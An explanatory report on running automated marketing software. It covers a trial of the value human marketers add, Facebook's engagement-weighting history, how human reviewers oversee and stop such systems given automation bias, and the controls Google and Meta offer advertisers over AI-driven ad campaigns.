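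| Lift in days per user with | Four months with marketers | Seven months without | Reported fall in lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| An app open directly from a notification | +65.3% (±1.31) | +57% (±0.11) | 12% |
| Any positive engagement | +2.8% (±0.19) | +2.4% (±0.21) | 15% |
| A step towards an order | +0.3% (±0.23) | +0.2% (±0.27) | 26% |
| A conversion | +0.3% (±0.24) | +0.2% (±0.27) | 26% |

Jeunen and colleagues conclude that active management brings a "performance premium" of about 12% to 26% in additional lift. These percentages measure how far the lift fell from its level with marketers. The premium would be 14% to 35% if the months without marketers were the baseline. Both ranges are percentages of the lift, not of sales. For every 10,000 days with a conversion that the standard messages would have produced, the executor produced about 10,030 with marketers and 10,022 without them.

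Even those eight days are uncertain. The later interval for conversions includes zero, and the two phases differ by 0.1%, give or take about 0.36% if their errors are independent. The trial therefore doesn't show that conversions fell when the marketers stopped. The falls in opens and engagement are too large to be chance. (The margin for opens is twelve times narrower in the second phase, which the paper doesn't explain, but the fall far exceeds both margins.)

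It is harder to say whether the marketers' absence caused those falls, because the two phases ran one after the other. The holdout corrects for seasonal changes in how much people order, but not for changes in how they respond to the executor's messages. New kinds of notification may attract clicks until people get used to them, which would make the marketers look more useful than they were. The executor's growing experience would make them look less useful. If staff kept improving the standard messages, the lift would shrink even if the executor did no worse.

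The lift rose while the marketers were active, stayed level for the first four months after they stopped, and then declined. This fits a library that slowly went stale, although fading novelty could produce a similar curve. The trial ended during the decline, so the lift might later have levelled off or disappeared. The seven-month average overstates the lift in the final stretch.

Jeunen and colleagues did report the decline, but they work for the supplier, and it suits the supplier to conclude that the software keeps working unattended and that the client's marketers are still useful.

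To isolate the human contribution, a company would have to run the alternatives at the same time, on randomly chosen groups that start with the same library and the same learned estimates:

| Group | What happens to the action library |
|---|---|
| Informed | Staff revise it using segment reports |
| Fresh | Other staff add as much new material without seeing results |
| Frozen | Nobody changes it |
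| Holdout | Not used; customers get the standard messages, which also stay fixed |

The difference between "fresh" and "frozen" would show the effect of new material, and the difference between "informed" and "fresh" would show what the reports add. Each group's executor must learn only from its own customers, or the frozen group would benefit from what the other executors learned. The trial should run well beyond four months, since the decline only began after that.

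It would also need a very large audience. With two equal groups drawn from the 7.9 million customers the executor served, the margin of error for a difference in conversions over seven months would be about ±0.17%, which is wider than the 0.1% in question. The delivery app could therefore measure how much its marketers add to opens and engagement, but probably not to orders.

### When to leave the system alone

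Staff should withdraw a message at once, without waiting for a test, if it gives a false deadline or promotes an offer that has ended. With most other findings, they have good reasons to wait. The interval may include zero, the change may spoil a test that is still running, or the executor may still be adjusting to the last change. Staff who revise the guidance every week also won't collect enough data to know what any version achieved.

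Lift stayed level for four months in the trial, which suggests that an app like this can leave its library alone for a few months without losing much. But the trial covered only one app, and its marketers had just spent four months building up the library. A sensible starting point would be to review the whole library every three months, keep the weekly check for harm, and adjust the interval once the company has its own figures.

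### When results arrive and little changes

Organisations also fail to make changes when they should. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) followed up 73 randomised trials by American city departments of new wording or designs for letters, emails and similar communications. The cities later used a tested version in only 27% of cases. They adopted 30% of the versions with a significant benefit and 25% of those with no benefit or a harmful effect, a difference that could easily be chance.

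Adoption depended on whether the communication had existed before the trial. The city adopted the change 67% of the time if it had, and 12% if it had not. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to inertia, since changing a letter that already goes out needs no new process. Companies may behave differently, but it seems wise to discuss the segment report at a meeting where staff already decide on next month's messages.

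In January 2018, the software that decides which posts each person sees in Facebook's News Feed began to favour "meaningful social interactions". Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim was to strengthen bonds between people and improve their well-being. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports from internal documents that the company also wanted to stop a decline in comments and other activity.

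Staff had a little over a month to settle the weights. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports that they drew on experiments and a survey that asked more than 69,000 people which interactions they found meaningful. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that "love" and "sad" earned the same five points as "angry", so the emoji weight didn't single out anger. However, angry comments earned as many points as kind ones.

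Facebook got early warnings that summer, when many users said in surveys that their feeds had got worse. In the autumn, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that its most divisive posts were the ones that spread. According to a November memo, posts with more negative comments got more clicks. By April 2019, Facebook's researchers were reporting that one Polish party's social media team blamed the algorithm for a rise in the share of its posts that were negative, from half to 80% by the team's own estimate. Facebook has said that political divisions long predate the algorithm change, but the memos leave little doubt that the information had reached people inside the company.

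The response was slow and partial. A 2019 proposal to cut the weight of emoji reactions fell through at the last moment, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. In spring 2020 Facebook stopped boosting posts likely to attract comments and shares further down a chain of reshares, but only for civic and health information. When staff proposed extending this, an internal memo gave Zuckerberg's position as "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI, the score for meaningful social interactions, was itself under suspicion, so a correction could be rejected because it lowered that score too much.

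Facebook planned to cut the angry emoji's weight to zero around October 2020. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that users then saw less misinformation and were as active as before, so the feared trade-off didn't appear, at least for this emoji. Staff can avoid Facebook's deadlock if, before a new reward goes live, they choose a separate measure they can use to overrule it and agree how much reward they would give up to improve that measure.

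The broader correction took until July 2022, four years after the first surveys. Facebook then reduced the weight of comments and shares for political content worldwide, according to the running log of changes in Stepanov and Gupta's *Political Content in Feeds* (2021). This also had side effects. Social Media Today relays a Wall Street Journal report that views of news publishers Facebook rated highly fell more than views of less trusted outlets, and that complaints about misinformation rose. In 2025 the company changed direction again and decided to treat political posts more like any others, according to Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*.

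## Deciding who reviews decisions and who can stop them

Facebook's staff could see the harm but couldn't correct it without Zuckerberg's agreement. A company that runs an executor should decide beforehand who reviews the executor's decisions and who may stop it.

### What five reviewers can see

If the delivery app's executor sends 7.9 million people slightly under two messages a week, it makes about 2 million decisions a day. Five reviewers who each check messages for six hours a day, at 30 seconds a message, get through

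5 × 6 × 120 = 3,600

messages, or 0.18% of the total. Suppose 200 of the day's decisions are faulty, for example because a discount goes to people who don't qualify for it. A random sample of 3,600 contains 0.36 of them on average, so the reviewers come across one about every three days. By then, some 550 customers have received a faulty message.

Reviewers find far more faults if they know where to look. Suppose all 200 faults lie in one segment of 20,000 decisions, such as offers to students. If the reviewers make 300 of their checks in that segment, they see 1.5% of it and find about three faults a day. Each of those checks is a hundred times as likely to find a fault as a random one, and 3,300 checks remain for everything else.

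A rise in switch-offs, a complaint or a recent change to the guidance may show reviewers where to look. Some faults produce none of these signs, which is a reason to check a random sample as well. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a review of payments in the American food-aid programme in which an AI flags suspicious cases for people to check. Even when the AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect, checking only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target. Adding ordinary review, which also finds errors in unflagged cases, raised that number to 27.

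An executor's average accuracy is a poor guide to how many reviewers it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. At the delivery app, even the lower share would require 592,000 checks a day and more than 800 reviewers.

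### Matching the review to the decision

*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, uses a simple break-even rule. If a full check of a draft takes 27 minutes and an error that slips through costs ten hours, checking every draft pays once more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. With an allowance for faults that reviewers miss, a check pays if

q · d · H > c

Here q is the share of decisions that are faulty, d the share of faults that reviewers catch, H the harm prevented by catching one, and c the cost of a check. When staff decide whether to require prior approval, H should include only harm that they couldn't repair afterwards.

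At the delivery app, q is 0.01% and a check takes 30 seconds. Even if reviewers caught every fault, approving each message in advance would be worthwhile only if a faulty message did harm equivalent to at least 83 hours of a reviewer's time. In the suspect segment, where q is 1%, the threshold falls to 50 minutes. Approval is easier to justify for a new text in the action library, because the executor may send it 100,000 times. If a check takes five minutes and one text in fifty has a fault, approval is worthwhile if a faulty text does harm equivalent to at least 0.15 seconds of staff time per recipient.

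Staff can't sensibly convert every harm into hours, but they can usually rank decisions well enough to choose:

| Decision | Harm if wrong | Can staff undo it? | Volume | Who looks, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text or offer in the action library | Repeats with every send | Only for later sends | Dozens a week | A person approves it first |
| Message to a customer who reported food poisoning | High for that person | No | A few a day | A person approves each one |
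| First days of a new reward | Unknown, possibly widespread | Partly, if they act within hours | Thousands, in a small trial group | A supervisor watches and can stop it |
| Greeting and hour of an ordinary offer | Small | The next message can differ | Nearly 2 million a day | Staff review totals each month |
| Who sees the courier advertisement | Serious, but visible only in totals | Only for later showings | Thousands a day | Staff review totals each day, with a threshold for stopping |

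*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) proposes a similar scheme for AI agents. Software may carry out low-risk actions by itself, a person confirms medium-risk ones, and high-risk ones need independent verification. In a checklist, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) likewise asks for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people is high and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere. But risk alone doesn't determine how decisions should be reviewed, since approving each showing of the courier advertisement wouldn't reveal its skew.

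*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into layers. People in the real-time layer correct or halt single outputs. Those in the systemic layer study totals over days or weeks and change the system, as the readers of a segment report do. Those in the compliance layer enforce legal and contractual duties. Someone who notices a problem they can't fix passes it to another layer, so a reviewer who keeps seeing the wrong discount should be able to reach the person who sets the eligibility rules.

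Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The exercise shows the template can expose gaps in a plan, but the researchers didn't measure whether overseers who use it catch more errors.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

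The capacity calculation was based on reviewers recognising every fault they see. Research on *automation bias* gives reason to doubt this. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. People may act on a system's wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the bias persists with new AI tools, and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

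In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had chosen the figures and put in the errors themselves. Participants caught 82% of errors such as a confused digit and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they had to recognise by applying the definitions on the screen.

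A misspelt restaurant name resembles the easy errors, while a discount offered to someone who doesn't qualify resembles the hard ones. If the delivery app's reviewers also caught 31%, random sampling would find a fault every nine days instead of every three, and the 300 targeted checks would find about one a day. The participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later tables. At that pace, five reviewers would check 2,250 messages a day.

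Participants who had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't fall. For the delivery app, where missing a fault is probably worse than raising a false alarm, this suggests letting reviewers flag a message with one click and leaving the correction to someone else.

Professional training doesn't remove the problem. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose twelve times between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some decided alone, some had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from an AI that used both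 and strongly favoured men. The researchers told this last group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people can override good advice to suit their own preferences. In interviews and workshops, participants said they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

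In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) compared what 41 policies and guidance documents expected of people with research on what people do. London police using live facial recognition judged matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended release, which increased detention and widened racial disparities. Green concluded that people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies create a false sense of security and shift blame to frontline staff. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt the algorithm.

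Human reviewers do sometimes catch a system's errors. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, where staff overrode many of its errors. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all tested specialists on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the others tested online workers with no stake in the outcome. Specialists on real tasks may therefore do better than Beck's participants. The professionals in Gaudeul's experiment were also specialists, but their task was to choose among strangers in an online game.

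Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who judged one case at a time, usually with the machine's answer in front of them. Green limits the term "oversight" to that situation. The delivery app's head of customer retention, reading a table of monthly totals, has no proposed answer to accept, so these error rates may not apply to her. She can still overlook a small segment or misread an interval, but the experiments don't show how often that happens. If a language model summarises the table and recommends withdrawing a message, her situation is much closer to the one the people in the experiments were in.

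### Helping reviewers do better

One remedy is to have reviewers form their own judgement before they see the machine's. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public and of the US Military Academy at West Point first identified what they saw, then received AI advice and could change their answer. People switched to wrong advice at a rate of 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Only a comparison with people who saw the advice straight away would show whether judging first had helped. Researchers also use this order to measure automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, explains that it lets them count the cases in which a correct first judgement gives way to a wrong suggestion.

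A reviewer at the delivery app can look at a customer's record and note what would be unacceptable before seeing what the executor chose, even though she can't guess which of 8,640 actions is best. If each check takes 90 seconds, five reviewers can do 1,200 a day, so it makes sense to reserve the method for suspect segments.

Another difficulty is that reviewers rarely see a real error, and planting fake ones helps with this. If one message in 10,000 has an error, a reviewer who checks 720 messages a day sees one about every 14 working days, which is too seldom to show whether she is alert. If one message in 100 is a fake with a known error, she sees about 144 in 20 working days. If she catches 60% of them, the company can estimate her detection rate to within eight percentage points either way. The fakes must be kept out of the sending system.

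Beck's experiment shows that planted errors can measure how well people review, but it gives less reason to think they make people more alert. Half the participants saw three wrong figures at the start and half saw three correct ones, and both groups did about equally well afterwards. The experiment used ten tables in one session, and the result might differ over months.

The choice of faults also matters. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. Human reviewers may have different blind spots, but a company should test them with omissions too, such as a discount offer that leaves out its minimum order.

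Companies can also have a second person recheck a sample of the messages that the first reviewer approved, without seeing the first verdict. Counting overrides can't replace these rechecks, since Green found that people often override algorithms for the worse. In Litvak's test, all the systems together caught 93 errors, because they missed partly different ones. It is unclear whether two people would complement each other as well. The gain also depends on which messages the second person rechecks. If one message in 10,000 is faulty, a hundred rechecks a day would include a faulty one only once in a hundred days, compared with once a day in the suspect segment.

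The case for limiting workload is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports conflicting findings on whether time pressure increases automation bias. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as focusing on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses.

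The number of facts a reviewer has to look up may be a better basis for a limit than the number of messages. In *Counting the Bandages*, an AI reviewer caught 32% of planted errors when it could look up one line of a company's accounts, 48% with three look-ups and 100% with nine. To check a discount, the delivery app's reviewer needs the offer's end date, the customer's eligibility and the number of messages already sent that week. She won't find all three in separate systems in 30 seconds, so software should show them beside the message.

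Reviewers also need authority to refuse. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), summarising the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), says that operators should be able to override decisions without fear of repercussions. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI output quickly. The judges in Green's review had plenty of authority, which suggests that authority alone won't improve decisions. But Gaudeul's professionals, who put the company first and wanted guidance, would probably have found it easier to refuse if a written rule had allowed it. At the delivery app, the rule might be that any reviewer can pause a text for two hours without asking, and that pauses never count against her.

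Even reviewers with authority may lose interest if their work seems to change nothing. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing chats between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. Each tutor commented on at least five chats a week. The tutors found the work repetitive, disagreed about what the assistant should do, and couldn't tell whether their comments had any effect.

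The researchers then added a filter for choosing chats and a page for sharing them with other tutors, and revised the assistant's instructions once, based on the tutors' comments. The filter helped tutors focus their effort, and the shared page gave them a sense of community, but the tutors still doubted that their interventions mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't make up for overseers' reports having no effect on what the system does. The study recorded how the tutors experienced the work, not how many errors they found. The delivery app can easily apply the lesson by sending reviewers a weekly note of which flags led to a change in the guidance.

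### Stopping the executor

Reviewers who work for six hours can't supervise an executor that sends messages for fourteen, so some stops have to be automatic. Code can pause the executor when a customer receives more messages than the cap allows or when the eligibility data stop updating. It can also monitor how often customers switch off notifications, provided the threshold suits the number of messages. If the normal rate is one switch-off per thousand messages, 2 million messages spread over 14 hours produce about 143 switch-offs an hour, a number that will almost never double by chance. In a segment with 20,000 messages a day, the normal figure is 1.4 an hour, and three or more will occur by chance in about one hour in six, so a daily count is a better alarm.

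A stop can be limited to part of a system. In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, the clinical lead suspends the AI only for the affected diagnoses, informs the technical team and reports the problem to the supplier. The delivery app could similarly let people stop one text, one segment, one channel or the whole executor. Reviewers might be allowed to stop a text or a segment, and the person on duty to stop a channel or the whole executor.

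Switching off the executor doesn't stop the messages it has already chosen. Suppose it picks everyone's message and hour early in the morning, and staff press stop at 10 a.m. If sending began at 8 a.m. and runs evenly until 10 p.m., about 286,000 messages have gone out and 1.7 million are waiting. If the company hands messages to its email and text providers an hour ahead, 143,000 of the waiting messages have already left its systems. The stop therefore has to block sending as well as choosing, and the contract with each provider should specify whether the provider can cancel a batch.

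Staff also have to decide what customers receive during a stop. For a few hours, sending nothing is safest, except for order confirmations and allergen warnings. Those must continue, so they need a route that doesn't pass through the executor. For a longer stop, the delivery app can send the standard messages that the holdout group already gets. These messages must count towards the same weekly cap as the executor's.

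A written procedure for the person on duty could read:

1. Stop new choices and block sending for the affected text, segment or channel. If the extent is unclear, stop everything.
2. Cancel the queue and ask the providers to cancel what they hold. Record how many messages went out after the stop.
3. Save the log and the version of the guidance in force, and keep the executor from learning from responses to the faulty messages.
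4. Tell customer service what happened, and decide whether to honour vouchers that customers received by mistake.
5. Send a correction if customers might act on false information, and otherwise leave them alone.
6. Switch to the standard messages if the stop will last more than a day, and mark those dates in the segment report so that nobody reads them as the executor's results.
7. Find the cause, have a second person confirm the repair, and restart with 1% of customers before restoring the rest.

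The fallback also depends on people who still know how to run a campaign by hand. Gaube and colleagues point out that relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it, and a team that hasn't scheduled a message for a year may struggle to do so in an emergency. Rehearsing twice a year on a small group of customers would maintain the skill and show how long the stop takes. If emptying the queue takes too long, the executor can choose each message an hour before sending it instead of in the morning, which cuts the number waiting at any time from 1.7 million to about 143,000.

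## What Google and Meta let advertisers see and change

The delivery app can stop its own executor, read its log and change its reward. When the app buys advertising from Google or Meta, the executor is the platform's own software, which chooses who sees the advertisement. The platform earns more when the app spends more.

This matters even if the software does exactly what the advertiser asked. On Google, an advertiser can set a *target CPA*, the average cost per acquisition (here, per order) that a campaign should aim for. Suppose an order is worth €22 to the app before advertising costs, and a campaign brings in 1,000 orders at €15 each. The app's staff set a target of €20. The software can now buy another 500 orders at €30 each, because 1,500 orders for €30,000 still average €20. The campaign has met its target with 50% more orders, and Google's income from it has doubled. But the app's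 profit has fallen from €7,000 to €3,000, because it lost €8 on each additional order. Staff can't see this from the average cost alone; they would also need to know the cost of the additional orders.

Google's *Performance Max* is a single campaign that runs across all of Google's advertising space. *AI Max* is a set of features that widen an ordinary campaign on Google Search. Meta's *Advantage+* is a set of tools that automate the audience, budget and look of advertisements on Facebook and Instagram.

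| | Performance Max | AI Max | Advantage+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser supplies | Goal, budget, texts, pictures, product data | Keywords, ads, website, budget | Goal, budget, texts, pictures, videos |
| Platform decides | Channel, audience, combination of text and picture | Further searches to match; with some settings, the wording and the landing page | Audience, placement, split of the budget; with some settings, changes to the ad itself |
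| Platform reports | Results by channel, search term and item | Searches matched, generated text, landing pages | Results by placement, region and type of person |
| Which settings bind | Exclusions by search word, device and age; limits on channel spending are only best effort | Excluded words, brands and pages; pinned text only in some set-ups | Opt-outs, though some advertisers report that features came back; placement exclusions, until Meta removes them |

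### Performance Max

Ads from a Performance Max campaign can appear on Search, YouTube, Discover, Gmail and Maps, and on partner sites in Google's Display Network and Search partners. More than a million advertisers used Performance Max by April 2025, according to Akabas (2025), a director of product management at Google Ads, in *Channel performance and more reporting coming to Performance Max*.

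For a long time, those advertisers did not get a full account of where their budget went. Google showed which texts and pictures produced the most conversions, but not what they cost, how many clicks they got or how often they were shown. An advertiser could learn that a video had led to 40 orders without knowing whether it had cost €100 or €1,000. In April 2025 Google announced that it would provide these figures, a full list of search terms, and a report of cost and results by channel, which Akabas calls "a top-requested feature".

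Akabas also warns against reading too much into the channel report. The decision to move money between channels should depend on what the next euro would bring in, which can differ from the average return. Suppose the delivery app's campaign spends €600 on Search, which brings in orders worth €2,400, and €400 on YouTube, which brings in €2,000. YouTube returns €5 per euro and Search €4, so staff might want to move €100 to YouTube. But if the last €100 spent on Search brought in €300 and the last €100 on YouTube brought in €150, the move would lose about €150 in orders. Google says its software works with the return on the next euro.

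The report, however, contains averages, so staff can't use it to check whether Google divided the money well. They have to trust the software or vary the budget and see what happens. They also had no general setting for dividing the money among channels, so an advertiser who disliked the split could see it but not change it.

Google added other controls first. In *Unlock more visibility and control in Performance Max* (August 2025), Google announced shared lists of *negative keywords*, words that keep an ad from appearing when a search contains them. A seller of luxury goods could use one list to exclude "cheap" and "bargain" from several campaigns. Advertisers could also choose devices and age ranges, and some could test a control for gender. These are real exclusions, but negative keywords apply only to Search and Shopping, so the seller's ad could still run on YouTube before a video about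 bargains.

The same update let advertisers see and remove text that Google had generated for landing pages it chose itself. The text appears in a report of what has already run, so advertisers are removing it afterwards rather than approving it in advance.

### Priorities, limits and the 0% setting

In October 2026 Google showed the trade publication Search Engine Journal some controls for dividing a budget among channels. Advertisers will be able to label a channel as high or low priority and limit the share of the daily budget that low-priority channels receive. Google plans to release the controls worldwide over several months.

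Google doesn't guarantee that spending will stay within the percentage limits. If the delivery app has a daily budget of €1,000 and limits Search partners to 20%, Google will try to keep spending there below €200 "on a best-effort basis", but it might spend €230. For most advertisers that would only be a nuisance, but a company that has promised its board or a regulator a fixed ceiling can't rely on this setting to enforce it.

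Google has confirmed that advertisers may set the limit to 0%, and Search Engine Journal takes this to mean that they can prevent spending on a channel. But Google reportedly describes the limit as best-effort, with no exception for zero, so 0% could block all spending or only be the lowest limit that Google tries to meet. An advertiser can test this by setting 0% and checking the channel report for any cost a week later. If even one showing would be unacceptable, it is safer to leave the channel out where the campaign type allows it, as Search campaigns do for the Display Network.

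Google also restricts channel choice in Performance Max by treating its own channels as one group. The delivery app could keep a campaign off partner sites but couldn't keep it off YouTube while leaving it on Search. Google is testing more detailed controls with a small number of advertisers.

Channel priorities also make little difference in a campaign that already spends less than its budget, because Google can fund every opportunity that meets the advertiser's target. Only the percentage limits have an effect there.

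Every channel is set to high priority by default, so some campaigns will change even if the advertiser does nothing. At present, a Search campaign that also uses the Display Network spends on Search first. Google will end this in February 2027, and spending may then shift between the two networks. For advertisers who want to keep roughly the current behaviour, Google recommends setting Display to low priority with a limit of 50%, which they will be able to do with one click.

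### AI Max

In an ordinary Search campaign, an advertiser chooses keywords and how closely a search has to match them. AI Max loosens that control in up to three ways. *Search term matching* finds further searches based on the advertiser's keywords, ads and web pages. *Text customisation* writes new headlines and descriptions. *Final URL expansion* sends people to whichever page of the advertiser's website Google thinks suits the search.

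Google is moving older features into AI Max automatically. Its own guide, Google's *About reporting in AI Max for Search campaigns*, gave September 2026 as the start for all of them, but the company later postponed one, Dynamic Search Ads, which builds ads from the content of a website. Adegbola (2026), in *Google sets AI Max migration timeline for Search campaigns*, reported the new schedule in August. What the move switches on depends on what the campaign used before, as Search Engine Journal sets out in a guide to auditing AI Max:

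| Older feature | Date of the move | Search term matching | Text customisation | Final URL expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically created assets | From September 2026 | On | On | Not switched on |
| Campaign-level broad match | From September 2026 | On | Not switched on | Not switched on |
| Dynamic Search Ads | February 2027 | On | On | On |

Google says the moves preserve existing settings, and the affected advertisers had already accepted some automation. But two campaigns can both show AI Max as active when Google writes the ad text in one and only widens the range of searches that trigger ads in the other.

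Mike Ryan of the advertising firm Smarter Ecommerce analysed 383 million impressions (single showings of an ad). In campaigns with AI Max, more than 25% of the impressions credited to exact-match keywords had come through AI Max's search term matching. Advertisers choose exact match when they want only searches with the same meaning as their keyword. If the delivery app bids on "grocery delivery", results from a search for "supermarket open Sunday" could therefore appear under that keyword, and staff would misjudge how well the keyword itself was doing.

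Those extra searches may still be relevant, since someone who finds the supermarket closed on Sunday may be glad of a delivery. But in one account that Ryan examined, searches for competitors made up 69% of all Search impressions, a share few advertisers would knowingly choose.

Pinning is another control that can stop working because of a setting elsewhere. Advertisers can *pin* a headline or description so that it always appears in a certain position, and some use this for legal disclaimers. When Final URL expansion is on, Google may choose a different page and write text to match it, dropping the pinned text. The same can happen if the advertiser specifies which pages AI Max should include. For example, if the delivery app pins "Minimum order €15" and then, as a further precaution, lists its grocery pages as the ones Google should use, Google may drop the minimum-order notice. Google advises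 advertisers who depend on pinning to avoid both settings.

Google reports much of this activity. The asset report marks generated text as "Google AI", the landing page report identifies the pages that AI Max chose, and the search terms report pairs each search with the headline and page that the person saw. An advertiser who filters for only AI Max matches will see figures that are too low, because the filter leaves out searches that Google groups as "other".

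Google also advises advertisers to wait at least two weeks before adding negative keywords, to add them sparingly, and to pursue their overall goals "instead of trying to make every match relevant". Waiting is reasonable when judging how profitable a search is, since a few days of data show little. At €500 a day, though, two weeks cost €7,000, and some matches are unacceptable even once. If the delivery app's wine offer appears on searches for help with drinking, staff should block those searches the same day, even if the software is still learning.

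### Advantage+ and its defaults

Mark Zuckerberg has described a future in which a business gives Meta a card number and a goal, and AI does everything else. Media buyers told Marketing Brew that this was still some way off, but Meta has been moving towards it. Its Andromeda system, which it began to introduce in late 2024, works best when advertisers upload many different ads and aim them at a broad audience. Meta then decides which ad suits which person.

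Meta often switches new features on for advertisers, who have to find them and switch them off. Hayley Owen of the agency Deutsch compares the search to Whac-A-Mole. Meta says that since March 2026, an advertiser who opts out of Advantage+ creative features, which alter ads, stays opted out in future campaigns. Before that, the features could be on again by default in a new campaign.

Switching off a list of features may not be enough to stop Meta from altering ads. Its software made the models in ads for the clothing brand Snag look thinner, though Snag's chief executive, Brie Read, believed she had refused everything. Read told Parisi that Meta alters 5% of each advertiser's ads in this way. Meta calls the changes tests on "a small share of ad impressions". The account setting that stops these tests is separate from the menus for each ad, which may explain Read's belief. According to Marketing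 Brew, Meta switched off the tests when Snag asked.

The agency Formada Social found that features it had disabled came back on, although its complaint may date from before the change in March. Ashley Banks of Iced Media, an official Meta partner, had seen no other case of AI-generated ads running without consent. But she confirmed that Meta switches many features on by default and that opting out means unticking "a lot of tiny menus".

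Meta says it doesn't penalise advertisers who opt out of AI features, and that using Advantage+ isn't a factor in how its system delivers ads. But if an advertiser sets enough controls by hand, the campaign may switch to a state called "Advantage+ off", which Meta says may reduce some benefits of automation. These statements are compatible, since losing the benefits of a tool isn't a penalty. However, the two look the same to an advertiser whose results drop after opting out, and Owen says she has accepted minor suggestions to avoid getting "dinged".

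Meta also plans to remove a control over where ads appear. In August, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta removes option to exclude ad placements* that Meta had begun warning some advertisers that they would lose the option to exclude a whole platform, such as Instagram, or individual *placements*, which are positions such as Facebook's search results or the space between videos. Meta had not given a date. Jeremy Schulkin of the agency Hawke Media already complains that Advantage+ spends too much on low-quality placements. Without exclusions, he could still measure the problem but would lose the most direct way to correct it. Google, meanwhile, is giving advertisers slightly more say over ad placement.

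Meta offers something close to prior approval to advertisers who create ads through its programming interface. According to Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*, developers have to opt in to each generative feature for each ad. If they create an ad with generated text in one step, it starts paused, and someone has to read the suggestions and activate it. The choice is crude, because a developer who dislikes one of the suggested texts has to create a new ad without the feature. Still, Meta can hold generated text until a person approves it, though whether it does depends on how the advertiser buys ads.

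### Who answers for changes that nobody requested

Bookshop.org, an online bookseller, found an illustration in one of its Meta ads that none of its staff had made. An update had opted its account in to a generative feature, which added the illustration to an ad that people had designed. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*, quotes the company as saying that Meta had "'enhanced' (or ruined, really)" the ad without its knowledge. Bookshop.org then switched off all of Meta's AI features for ads. The case came to light in October 2026, months after Meta began saving opt-outs. A saved opt-out may not cover a feature introduced later or one that an update switches on.

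The agency Exverus told the magazine Adweek that Meta's AI had translated text, added links and made images from brands' photographs, sometimes in campaigns where nobody had enabled the features. Exverus took live ads down to remove the changes. AdExchanger's *Meta’s Slop Problem; What’s A Media Buyer To Do?* describes an ad for the outdoor brand REI that showed a bicycle with two handlebars. When asked about such errors, a Meta spokesperson pointed to the terms that leave it to advertisers to review AI output.

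Meta then proposed to broaden that responsibility. Adweek reported that a new section on AI features in Meta's revised Commercial Terms, due on 30 October 2026, would make advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever those features create or change, including features that Meta switches on itself. An advertiser who disagreed could stop using Meta for business. Rijo (2026) points out in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* that continuing to advertise would count as acceptance.

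That section is not in force. On 23 October Meta moved the start date of its new terms to 20 November, and on 5 November it paused them indefinitely, according to Tameez (2026) in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*. The section's exact wording is hard to confirm. Rijo couldn't open Meta's preview to check the quotations, and by 10 November the American and British previews had gone, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*. The public's knowledge of the section therefore comes from Adweek.

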